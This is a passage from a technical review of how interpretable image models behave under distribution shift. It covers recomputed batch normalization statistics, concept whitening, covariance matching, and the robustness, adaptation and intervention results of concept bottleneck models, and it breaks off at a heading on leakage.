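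In the other, they recomputed the statistics of only the last batch normalization layer. The network did noticeably worse than when every layer's statistics were frozen. But when they built a network with a single normalization layer, just before the output, recomputing that layer's statistics gave most of the usual gain. A network with concept whitening usually has one whitening layer among many batch normalization layers. Recomputing only the whitening layer's statistics might therefore make the network perform worse, and a developer would also have to decide whether to recompute the others.

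### Where the gains disappeared

Recomputing the statistics did not help on every kind of shift. *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) tests it on datasets where the training and test images differ in more than quality. In PACS, for example, a network learns from three of four sources (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and then classifies images from the fourth. The table compares accuracy with frozen and fully recomputed statistics. All rows are for ResNet-50 except ImageNet-A, which uses DenseNet-121.

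| Target pictures | Experiment | Frozen | Recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | Schneider and colleagues | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled together | Schneider and colleagues | 38.9% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | Schneider and colleagues | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| ObjectNet (a separate collection of objects) | Schneider and colleagues | 21.8% | 24.0% |
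| ImageNet-v2 (new photographs, collected like the originals) | Nado and colleagues | 62.0% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected because networks fail on them) | Nado and colleagues | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| VLCS | You and colleagues | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| PACS | You and colleagues | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| Office-Home | You and colleagues | 66.5% | 63.9% |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same corruptions. In the second row, each batch mixes different kinds and severities, and the accuracy gain shrinks from 11.5 points to 0.2. New statistics can only correct what the images in a batch have in common. Nado and colleagues still found better calibration than with frozen statistics when they mixed as many as 19 corruptions. These results are compatible because calibration can improve even when accuracy doesn't. On ImageNet-v2, recomputing the statistics lowered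 accuracy by 3.7 points but reduced the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065.

The accuracy loss on ImageNet-v2 probably reflects sampling error. The new photographs resemble the training ones, so the frozen statistics are still right, and recomputing them from a small batch only adds noise. Schneider and colleagues saw the same effect on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where accuracy with recomputed statistics approached the frozen network's as the batch grew.

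You and colleagues found that recomputing the statistics did worse than freezing them on large shifts such as Office-Home, even with batches of 200, so sampling error does not explain the losses they report. To find the cause, they trained a new classifier on the target activations, using target labels. It made fewer errors with recomputed statistics than with frozen ones. Recomputing had made the classes easier to separate, but the old classifier's weights no longer fitted the activations. Duan's probes failed in a similar way after model updates. A concept axis is also a fixed direction, so it could fail like the old classifier even where recomputing makes the activations easier to separate.

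To fix this, they changed the statistics only slightly, keeping 90% of the weight on the training values for classification and 70% for labelling street scenes. With the 70% weighting, a network trained on video-game images improved from 28.4% to 43.9% on real streets.

The benefit of recomputing statistics also shrank as training datasets grew. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing lowered the mean corruption error of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 66.6 to 56.7 when it was trained only on ImageNet. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the same network scored 51.7 with frozen statistics and 51.6 with recomputed ones, and a bigger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found that recomputing also hurt a network pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large dataset already contains many images that resemble the corrupted ones.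 The large gains reported in 2020 therefore came from networks with modest training data and should not be expected of current image models.

### Small batches and uneven streams

The early experiments mostly used random batches in which every picture had the same corruption. Later experiments used less favorable conditions and showed that recomputing the normalization statistics could be much worse than keeping the ones from training.

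The benefit of recomputing the statistics can depend on batch size. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) reports that a frozen network had an error rate of 43.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures with mixed corruptions. TENT, which recomputes the statistics and also adjusts each layer's scale γ and offset β, reduced the error to 39.8% with batches of 200. The error rose to 57.1% with batches of 64 and to 90% with single pictures, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Since TENT also changes γ and β, the statistics may not be the only cause. Schneider and colleagues could reduce error with a single picture because they kept most of the weight on the training statistics.

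A second problem is that pictures often arrive in related groups. Suppose a car with a camera waits behind a bus for a minute. Every picture in the batch contains the bus, so subtracting the batch mean removes much of the evidence for it. *NOTE* (2022) describes how normalization is more likely to remove content the network needs when the stream is correlated. *ADVMEM* (2025) uses video clips that each follow one object for 64 frames, so even its default batch of 64 contains only one object. Its models did worse with smaller batches.

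Uneven class proportions have a similar effect even in a random stream. According to *UniTTA* (2024), they bias recomputed statistics towards the most common classes, as expected from the prevalence examples above. *UniTTA* instead computes statistics for each class and averages them with equal weight. Because the target data is unlabeled, the classes must come from the model's own guesses, which are least reliable when a shift is severe. For streams that mix several kinds of shift, *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) divides the incoming images into groups and normalizes each separately.

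The newest methods rely less on batch statistics. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that adjusting normalization statistics may not be enough when conditions keep changing, and calls for methods that work with any type of network. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) note that a single picture contains little information about a distribution. They instead derive a fixed target for each class from the trained classifier, and move each incoming picture's features towards the target for its predicted class. With pictures arriving one at a time, this gave the highest average accuracy in all sixteen combinations of network, protocol and stream order that they tested. However, this is a different kind of intervention from replacing normalization statistics, and nothing in it keeps a named concept on its axis.

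Concept whitening would be more sensitive to all of these conditions than batch normalization, because it needs a full covariance matrix from the same batch.

### Networks without batch normalization

Some networks have no stored averages to replace. Group normalization, for example, divides a layer's entries into groups and computes each group's mean and variance from the current picture alone. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with it and measured a mean corruption error of 72.4, which is lower than batch normalization's error with frozen statistics (76.7) but higher than its error with recomputed ones (62.2). When they shuffled the corruptions, group normalization was the most accurate of the three, at 42.7%, compared with about 39% for batch normalization with either set of statistics.

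*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also reports that, when models kept updating during use, those with group or layer normalization were more stable than those with batch normalization under mixed shifts, small batches and imbalanced classes. They still failed in some cases.

Activations can shift even when normalization is stable. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corrupted images also shift the activations of networks without batch normalization, but that the mismatch is spread through the weights, where it is harder to correct. The same applies to language models. A developer can update a probe's stored mean, but the model itself has no stored averages to update.

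### Matching covariances

Recomputing means and variances does not correct the correlations between entries. After Nado and colleagues recomputed the means and variances, the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer was closer to its training form but still visibly different. Real corruptions therefore change the covariance that a frozen whitening matrix depends on.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, introduced a method called ShiftMatch that corrects covariances as well. With m and S for the target mean and covariance, and μ and Σ for the training ones, it changes an activation h to

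h′ = Σ^(1/2) S^(−1/2) (h − m) + μ.

S^(−1/2) whitens the target activations, and Σ^(1/2) then gives them the covariance of the training activations. On the training data the two steps cancel, so the method works on an existing network without retraining.

A full covariance matrix over every entry and position would be enormous, so ShiftMatch treats each entry of the activation separately and matches how its values at different positions vary together, with one matrix for height and another for width. This suits blur because blurring weakens fine detail by a fixed factor at each scale, and these factors affect the correlations between neighbouring positions. Wang and Aitchison prove that ShiftMatch removes such a blur perfectly if it has unlimited pictures and the clean target pictures have the same spatial statistics as the training ones. ShiftMatch did poorly when the whole picture was moved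 sideways, which is a different type of change. They add that the networks in that test had not trained on displaced pictures, which would also have hurt performance.

On CIFAR-10 images with the strongest corruption, recomputing only means and variances raised the accuracy of a Bayesian network, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, by 21.9 points. ShiftMatch, which also uses covariances, raised it by 24.6 points. For ensembles of 50 ordinary networks, the gains were 10.6 and 12.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the means and variances. ShiftMatch also did better than recomputed batch normalization on ImageNet-C, with target statistics from batches of 1,000 images. Both methods need the images in each batch to have similar corruption.

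These results are weak evidence about concept whitening, which uses correlations between entries rather than between positions. If a developer applied the same formula across the 512 entries, just before a frozen whitening layer, that layer would subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), leaving S^(−1/2)(h − m). Recomputed whitening gives the same output, so the "sky" and "airplane" axes would turn as they did in the airport example.

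Whitening may have a separate benefit while a probe is being fitted. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) studies probes that could rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the label, such as the capital letters in the threat example. Among all directions that separate the training examples by a required margin, whitening favours the one with the smallest average squared margin. This discourages probes that classify some examples by a much larger margin than required, as a probe that relies on a shortcut often does when the shortcut is present. The benefit comes from fitting the probe to labelled examples of both classes. Concept whitening only maximizes the average score of a concept's own pictures, so the argument doesn't apply to its axes.

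### The missing test of concept whitening

No published experiment appears to have measured the axes of a concept whitening network on shifted images. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method by arranging the concepts in a tree, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) aligned axes with properties of molecules. On the larger of two sets of bird concepts, Barton and colleagues' version had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for a concept bottleneck model. Both models were tested on images like those they were trained on, so we don't know whether the advantage would hold for blurred images or images from a new camera.

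The closest measurement comes from bottleneck models with frozen statistics. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) deleted random pixels from a photograph of a cockatoo, which lowered the raw score of its top concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The frozen standard deviation for that concept was 0.00003, so the standardized score dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an egret. As the theory predicts, the small source variance magnified the change. At the highest severity, the top concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the model.

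Zhang and colleagues did not try recomputed statistics. Their measure compares concepts within one picture, whereas the ranking test compares pictures on one concept. If fog lowered every picture's "wing" score by 3 and left "beak" unchanged, the top concept would change in many pictures, but "wing" would still pass the ranking test and a recomputed mean would fully repair the damage. We therefore can't tell from the figures how much of the reordering is repairable.

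Recovered task accuracy doesn't show whether the axes match their names. Swapping the names "airplane" and "bed" on two axes wouldn't change how the network classifies any picture, because the network doesn't use the names in its computation. Accuracy can also recover through the unnamed axes, which make up more than 500 of the 512 axes in the networks of Chen and colleagues. If the airplane axis actually responds to blue sky and fog weakens that response, recomputing the statistics may restore it, and both classification accuracy and the axis's AUROC may rise. The axis would still fail the reference test because the restored response is to sky.

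*ConceptBasis* (2026) makes this criticism of concept whitening even without a shift, and proposes estimating all concept directions jointly so that the part of the score due to "sky" is attributed to "sky". *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) trained a concept whitening network on handwritten digits and ran the original method's checks: correlation between axes, AUROC and similarity between concepts. The network passed all three, but its concept scores could still leak information about one another. A good AUROC on corrupted pictures would therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

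A direct test would be fairly easy to run, since the code, the concept crops and the corruptions are all public. One could corrupt held-out crops and score each axis with frozen statistics, with a mean and standard deviation recomputed for each score, and with a recomputed W. AUROC would serve for the ranking test, and the error rates at the old cut-off for the threshold test. The reference test would need extra pictures, such as airplanes inside hangars and blue skies with no airplane, with the same corruptions applied to both kinds.

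## Experiments on concept bottleneck models with changed images

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label in two stages. The first, g, turns an input x into scores for a list of named concepts. The second, f, computes the label f(g(x)) from those scores alone, whereas a network with concept whitening can also use hundreds of unnamed axes. However, a bottleneck model's scores can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage.

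In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared three ways to train the two stages. For an independent bottleneck, they trained g to predict human concept labels and separately trained f to predict the final label from those same human labels. For a sequential bottleneck, they trained g first and then trained f on g's output. For a joint bottleneck, they trained both together, minimizing the error on the final label plus λ times the error on the concepts.

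The main image test of concept bottleneck models used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while linear probes fitted afterwards to a standard network got 9% wrong. So building the attributes in during training helped the models identify them in pictures like those used in training. The bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate at identifying species, with an error between 20% and 24%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

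The attribute labels for individual photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, every crow got the label "black wings". This makes the labels cleaner, but gives all birds of one species the same 112 labels.

### Birds on new backgrounds

To test the models under distribution shift, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto another background. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. The researchers shuffled these pairings for the test images, which placed the cuckoos in coffee shops. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the three bottleneck models misclassified 48.2% to 49.6%.

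Their explanation is that many species share each attribute. The training pictures show black wings against many backgrounds, so the background predicts black wings poorly even though it predicts the species perfectly.

The bottleneck models got about eight of the 112 attributes per bird (7%) wrong on the shuffled pictures, compared with about four on ordinary photographs, though some of the increase may come from the cutting and pasting. Eight errors are enough to confuse similar species, so a model can get most attributes right and still misclassify nearly half of the birds.

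This result is early evidence that bottlenecks make a model more robust, but Koh and colleagues wrote that it depends on the choice of concepts and on the shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. The test also leaves the birds unchanged. A cuckoo in a coffee shop still has the usual attributes of a cuckoo, so a model could predict the concepts well by recognizing the cuckoo and outputting the attributes that cuckoos had in training.

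### Concepts on top of a foundation model

Many later bottleneck models don't train g from scratch. They start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and leave its weights alone. Choi and colleagues used versions of CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image into an embedding φ(x), and the bottleneck model computes

concept scores = Cφ(x) and class scores = WCφ(x) + b.

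Each row of C is the direction for one concept, and W holds the weight of each concept for each class. Together they form a linear classifier on the embedding whose weights must have the form WC. Comparing it with an unrestricted linear classifier on the same embedding shows whether the concepts hurt or help performance. Choi and colleagues also compared zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matches the image to sentences such as "a photo of a dog" without training on the source data.

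The experiments used three versions of C. The example-based version finds each direction from pictures with and without the concept. The text-based version starts from a list of concepts written by GPT-3. The learned version uses whichever directions give the best accuracy, so they may not correspond to anything a person could name.

Choi and colleagues describe three ways a concept bottleneck model can fail. Under noise or blur, the concept scores can change even though the concepts in the picture haven't. When the mix of concepts changes, the scores may still be right, but the weights W reflect the old mix. The list of concepts may also lack one that the new pictures require.

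Their method, CONDA, has one step for each failure. Because the target pictures have no labels, it uses pseudo-labels from either the zero-shot classifier or the plain linear classifier, whichever is more confident. It then adjusts the model batch by batch.

1. **Align the concept scores.** CONDA changes C so that pictures with a given pseudo-label get concept scores like those of the same class in the source data. For this it stores the mean and covariance of the source scores for each class and measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from a target picture's scores to each class. The step minimizes the logarithm of the distance to the picture's own class divided by the average distance to the others, plus a penalty for moving C away from its original values.
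2. **Refit the classifier.** With C held still, CONDA adjusts W and b to predict the pseudo-labels, with a penalty that keeps most concept weights small.
3. **Add concepts.** CONDA adds a few new directions (usually five) with their own weights and discourages them from overlapping with the old ones.

The table gives the average accuracy per class, in percent, first on the source data and then on the target data. For bottleneck models, a third number gives the accuracy on the target data after CONDA.

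| Model | CIFAR10, corrupted | Waterbirds | Metashift | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 91.2 → 66.7 | 82.6 → 61.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 77.7 → 84.6 |
| Plain linear classifier | 93.3 → 84.1 | 97.4 → 54.1 | 97.3 → 80.4 | 92.1 → 93.7 |
| Example-based bottleneck | 92.6 → 82.6 → 84.4 | 97.8 → 32.0 → 60.7 | 97.9 → 84.5 → 93.7 | 89.1 → 89.7 → 91.2 |
| Learned bottleneck | 96.3 → 89.8 → 85.1 | 98.8 → 45.0 → 61.1 | 97.2 → 90.5 → 93.8 | 97.0 → 95.0 → 92.5 |
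| Text-based bottleneck | 95.2 → 81.2 → 84.6 | 98.8 → 46.2 → 62.7 | 98.0 → 83.7 → 93.9 | 94.2 → 91.8 → 93.2 |

In the Waterbirds source data, waterbirds always appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, and the target data reverses this. With two classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the example-based bottleneck, at 32.0%, was mostly following the background. It did much worse than the plain linear classifier, which fell to 54.1%. Koh and colleagues found the reverse with their pasted birds.

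The concept lists account for much of the difference. Koh and colleagues' concepts all described birds. The example-based list for Waterbirds came from categories for nature, colour and texture, and had no concepts for parts of a bird. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports this explanation. In that paper, retraining a linear bottleneck model with only bird-related concepts raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 13 points, while using only background concepts lowered it by 7 to 12 points.

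Accuracy can also collapse when the concept scores are correct. If "lake" scores high on every picture of a lake, the label has kept its meaning, and the mistake is in the weight that connects lakes to waterbirds. Accuracy on the final label can't distinguish this case from one where the "lake" score has stopped tracking lakes.

### Where adaptation stops helping

After adaptation with CONDA, all three bottleneck models scored between 60.7% and 62.7% on Waterbirds, close to the 61.1% of the zero-shot classifier that supplied some of the pseudo-labels. When Choi and colleagues used the true labels instead, the example-based model reached 95.4%. This is an upper limit that no developer could reach in practice, because the model adapts using the true labels of the same pictures it then classifies. On corrupted CIFAR100, true labels gave 97.3%, far above the 66.0% the model scored on clean pictures.

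Pseudo-labels can also make a good model worse. The model with the learned bottleneck classified 89.8% of corrupted CIFAR10 images correctly before adaptation with CONDA and 85.1% after it. The two classifiers that supplied its pseudo-labels had accuracies of 66.7% and 84.1%. Choi and colleagues used mild corruption, the second of five levels, because the strongest level degraded the foundation model too much for it to give usable pseudo-labels. They also added the strongest level of noise to Metashift, a dataset of cats and dogs photographed in changing surroundings. There, aligning the scores and refitting the classifier lowered the example-based model's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%, and its accuracy on the worse of the two classes from 85.0% to 39.8%.

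Adaptation helped when the classifiers supplying the pseudo-labels were better than the bottleneck model, and checking that requires some labelled target pictures.

### Whether an adapted concept keeps its name

CONDA's alignment step changes the direction that a concept name refers to, using only class labels, without any labels for which images contain a concept such as water.

A small example with our own numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose each embedding has two entries. The first is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and the second is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The "water" direction starts as (1, 0), so waterbirds in the source data, which are on water, score +1. In the target data, waterbirds are on land and have the embedding (−1, 1), so they score −1. The alignment step has to bring this score back to +1. It can do so by changing the direction to (0, 1),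 which detects waterbirds, or to (−1, 0), which detects land. In both cases the scores match the source scores and the model classifies every bird correctly, but the "water" direction no longer measures water.

The penalty for moving C limits this, and Choi and colleagues set it 25 times higher for Waterbirds than for CIFAR10. With a weak penalty, alignment alone reduced accuracy in the worse Waterbirds class to almost zero. Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came from refitting W and b, which doesn't change the concept directions.

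The alignment step is better justified for low-level shifts, because the concepts are unchanged and restoring their scores is the right aim. Alignment also helped most on these shifts. It still works with class averages, so it can't guarantee that each picture gets the right concept scores.

Choi and colleagues check names after adaptation. They run all target pictures through an adapted direction and compare its scores with CLIP's similarity between each picture and each candidate word. They name the direction after the word whose similarities best match its scores, provided the cosine similarity between the two sets of values exceeds 0.8. On Waterbirds, three of the five added directions got the names "feathers", "wings" and "beak", which would fill the gap in the original list.

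This check is weaker than the threshold suggests, because the published formula computes cosine similarity without first subtracting the averages. If four pictures score 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 on a direction and have CLIP similarities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 to a word, the two lists rank the pictures in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.92. The check can also miss a wrong name because of the target data. Every waterbird in the Waterbirds target set stands on land, so a direction that detects land and one that detects waterbirds respond to the same pictures.

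After the second step, land concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as an explanation better suited to the new data, and it does describe the target pictures accurately. But it replaces one accidental association with its opposite, so the adapted model would presumably do badly on the old pictures. Only a reference test, with water and waterbirds in separate pictures, could show whether an adapted direction still represents the concept it was named after.

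### Noise, blur and missing pixels

The concept scores of these models are often less stable than the embeddings they are computed from. Zhang and colleagues tested three bottleneck models built on CLIP with ten kinds of image corruption. At the highest severity, the embeddings of clean and corrupted ImageNet pictures still had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. The order of the concept scores changed much more, with a rank correlation of only 0.41 to 0.48 between clean and corrupted pictures. On CUB, species accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%.

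The plain linear classifier again did better than the bottleneck models. At medium severity, it classified 56.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 45.1% to 53.2% for the bottleneck models. On CUB, it classified 59.1% correctly, compared with 35.1% to 50.8%.

Some concepts were much less stable than others. In one of the models, where each concept comes from a cluster of picture fragments, the least stable concepts were low-resolution slivers, and the most stable ones showed whole objects. Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable concepts and retrained the final classifier on clean pictures. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by only 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet, but by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped.

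The design of the concept layer also matters. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures the overlap between the concepts active before and after corruption, dividing the number active in both cases by the number active in either. The overlap for its model, which arranges concepts in a curved space, stayed above 0.7 on CIFAR100 images at every severity. The overlap for a text-based bottleneck model was about 0.35 lower throughout.

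Results like these have led to contradictory claims about whether bottlenecks make a model more or less robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to differences in what researchers changed and where they measured the effect. They used an image generator to change pictures either smoothly or by switching named concepts, and tested a standard network and a bottleneck model with the same backbone. On bird pictures, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often at every strength of change, but after correction for multiple comparisons only the difference with five switched concepts was statistically significant. On pictures from ten everyday classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. A bottleneck doesn't seem to make a model robust by itself, and the outcome seems to depend on the concept list and the type of change.

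### Birds with one substituted attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the predicted concepts were correct, whereas most of the experiments so far measured the final label or how far concept scores moved. Its dataset contains 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

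Given such requests, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. To prevent this, Bader and colleagues generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that normally has the attribute. Their generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they averaged the noise predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar, and they loosened this link towards the end so that the pictures could diverge. They made 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute, kept the best 50 according to a model that answers questions about images, and had people check samples. The annotators judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct.

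A standard independent bottleneck model got 96.7% of the attributes right on real test photographs of familiar species. On the altered birds, it detected the new attribute 40.8% of the time. The best model was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. It detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for people.

Bader and colleagues point out that every model scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss. This comparison is not very informative on its own, because a model that rarely predicts any attribute will miss most of the new ones. A more informative comparison is between how often a model predicts the new attribute and how often it still predicts the one that was removed. The table's last column covers only the attributes that also appear in the altered pictures.

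| Model | Predicts the new attribute | Still predicts the removed one | Accuracy on real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent, with labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
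| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

The two models with the best scores on real photographs predicted the absent attribute more often than the visible one. For a jay with a yellow crown, they were more likely to output "blue crown" than "yellow crown". (People score only 79.4% on the real photographs because the figure measures how often labels for single photographs agree with the majority label for the species.)

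In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six types of bottleneck model. Five of them got 95% or 96% of the concepts right on CUB. On the altered birds, the six detected the new attribute 28% to 34% of the time and still predicted the removed one 39% to 50% of the time. One of the six was a concept embedding model they trained themselves, with rates of 32.6% and 47.7%. Bader and colleagues' version did better, so its result may depend on details of training.

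### Concepts learned as bundles

These errors make sense if the models learned each species' attributes as a set rather than individually. Because all blue jays share the same 112 training labels, a network can get every concept right by recognizing a blue jay and outputting the blue jay's list. The training data contain at most 200 such lists, out of 2¹¹² possible combinations of 112 yes-or-no attributes. The training loss does not favour a network that detects crown attributes from the crown over one that infers them from the species.

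Training on labels for individual photographs should weaken the bundles, and it did in the independent model, where the new attribute scored slightly higher than the removed one. The model still wasn't good at the task, partly because those labels are noisy.

The bundle explanation also fits the background test. A model that looks up attributes by species would do fairly well on a cuckoo in a coffee shop, since the bird itself is unchanged. If it misclassified the cuckoo as a similar species, it would output that species' list and still get most attributes right. So the 7% concept error that Koh and colleagues measured doesn't show that the model could detect each attribute separately.

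The altered pictures are generated and the training pictures are photographs, so some of the errors may come from the generator's style. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species whose generated pictures a bird classifier recognized every time. Style alone also wouldn't explain why the models still predict the species' original attribute. A comparison with unaltered generated birds would show how much of the drop is due to style.

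Large-scale pretraining reduces the problem but does not remove it. Bader and colleagues had CLIP and similar models choose the attribute from a list, where random guessing would be correct 9.3% of the time. The best model chose the new attribute 46.8% of the time. Every model chose the removed attribute 18% to 27% of the time, about two to three times the chance rate. Bottleneck models that use CLIP for their concept scores are therefore likely to inherit some bundling.

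Alshami and colleagues looked for the same weakness by estimating which pixels drive each concept score. On CUB, one method attributed only 26% to 40% of the influence to the body part that the concept describes. Another method gave 53% to 68% for the same models, so the exact figures are unreliable, but both methods attributed a good part of the score to pixels outside that body part.

These models rank familiar birds well but fail the reference test. The failure shows up only with new combinations, which a concept-level shift produces.

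### Robots with unfamiliar feet

Researchers can't completely control which concepts matter in real photographs. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses generated pictures of cartoon robots, where a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. One relevant concept is whether the feet are pointy or flat. There are five pointy and five flat foot shapes, but the training pictures contained only six of the ten.

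If the people labelling the training data list the six foot shapes they see as six separate concepts, a robot with a seventh shape gets "no" for all six, and the model cannot represent whether its feet are pointy. Even when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value, the model was right on only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointy or flat" as a single concept, the figures were 91% and 93%. The experiment isolates the effect of an incomplete concept list, which Choi and colleagues warned about, from all other causes of error.

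Skirzyński and colleagues also examined the vectors inside a concept embedding model. These vectors can carry information beyond the listed concepts. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet identified the foot shape with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on familiar shapes was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors therefore still encoded foot shape, but not in a form that a probe fitted to the source data could reliably use. Duan found much the same after model updates.

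The choice of concept names therefore matters before training starts. A broad concept such as "pointy feet" can cover shapes that nobody has seen yet, which a list of narrow concepts can't do. The robots are simple drawings, so the percentages won't apply to photographs, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how a robot looks.

### Other laboratories and hospitals

Medical images differ between sites because laboratories use different stains, scanners and protocols. Choi and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models to detect cancer in lymph node slides from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset, then tested them on slides from another hospital. Accuracy hardly changed: the example-based bottleneck went from 89.1% to 89.7%, and the text-based one from 94.2% to 91.8%. But when the models used a foundation model pretrained mainly on chest X-rays, both fell to about 67% at the new hospital.

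The example-based concepts for these slides were colours and textures, which a different stain changes. Choi and colleagues report only how often the models detected cancer. That accuracy was stable, but it doesn't show whether a colour concept still responded to the same colour.

*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies images of skin and white blood cells from different sources. Its method needs as few as four images per class from the new site, labelled with a diagnosis or cell type but not with concepts. The method looks for concepts whose scores vary much more at the new site than in the source data. It then switches off concepts that respond when they shouldn't and amplifies useful ones that respond too weakly. Because the method doesn't retrain the model, performance on the original images stays about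 the same.

The published reviews of the paper compare the method with retraining. On blood cells from a new source, the method reached an F1 score of 22.93 out of 100, while a model retrained on images from that source reached 75.83. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. One reviewer recommended rejection partly because a score of 22.93 is of little practical use.

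In their reply, He and colleagues pointed out that retraining lowered the F1 score on the original cells from 99.65 to 69.92. They also noted that, on the skin images, correcting the retrained model's concepts by hand brought little benefit or made its diagnoses worse, which suggests that the concept scores had changed meaning. The retraining used only image labels, so, as in CONDA's alignment step, nothing kept the concept scores matched to their names while the weights changed.

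Only the skin images had concept labels at both sites. For the blood cells, He and colleagues could measure whether the model predicted the right cell type, but not whether it identified the right features in the cell. A hospital that wants to rely on the concepts would need its experts to label them on some of its own images, an expense these methods are meant to avoid.

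## Experiments in which people correct concepts on shifted inputs

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer from named concepts, so a person who notices a wrong concept can correct it. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs in a noisy X-ray can set the "bone spurs" score to 1 and have the model recompute its diagnosis. Researchers call this a concept intervention. The second stage f uses the true values for the corrected concepts and the model's predicted scores for the rest. In the experiments below, a program makes the corrections by copying the true values from the dataset's labels.

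Interventions also test whether the concept layer still governs the output. If it does, correct concept values should raise accuracy and false ones should lower it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tries both, and reports that false values hurt a concept embedding model less than they hurt a model designed with fewer ways for information to bypass its concepts. An intervention overwrites the output of the first stage, g, so it only shows whether the second stage, f, uses the concepts. It can't replace the reference test, which checks whether g's "bone spurs" score tracks bone spurs.

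The right value to overwrite a score with isn't always obvious. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models learn to predict a concept from its internal representation, but don't define which representation corresponds to a given concept value. When scores run from 0 to 1, researchers overwrite them with 0 or 1. For unbounded scores, Koh and colleagues suggested the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent", values that also stay fixed when the inputs shift.

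### How information gets around the concepts

Leakage means that a model's representation of a concept carries information that the true concept label doesn't. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a score of 0.95 for zebras and 0.75 for tigers. Both scores mean "yes", but f can use the difference to tell the animals apart. If a person corrects both to 1, that difference disappears. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the answer Y as

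I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Cᵢ is the true label, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Many designers allow leakage on purpose because their concept lists are incomplete. A hybrid model adds unnamed entries alongside the named scores. A concept embedding model computes two vectors per concept from each picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability. Both vectors can carry other details of the picture to f. Correcting the concept only selects one of the vectors, so f can still receive those details.

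### Leakage poisoning

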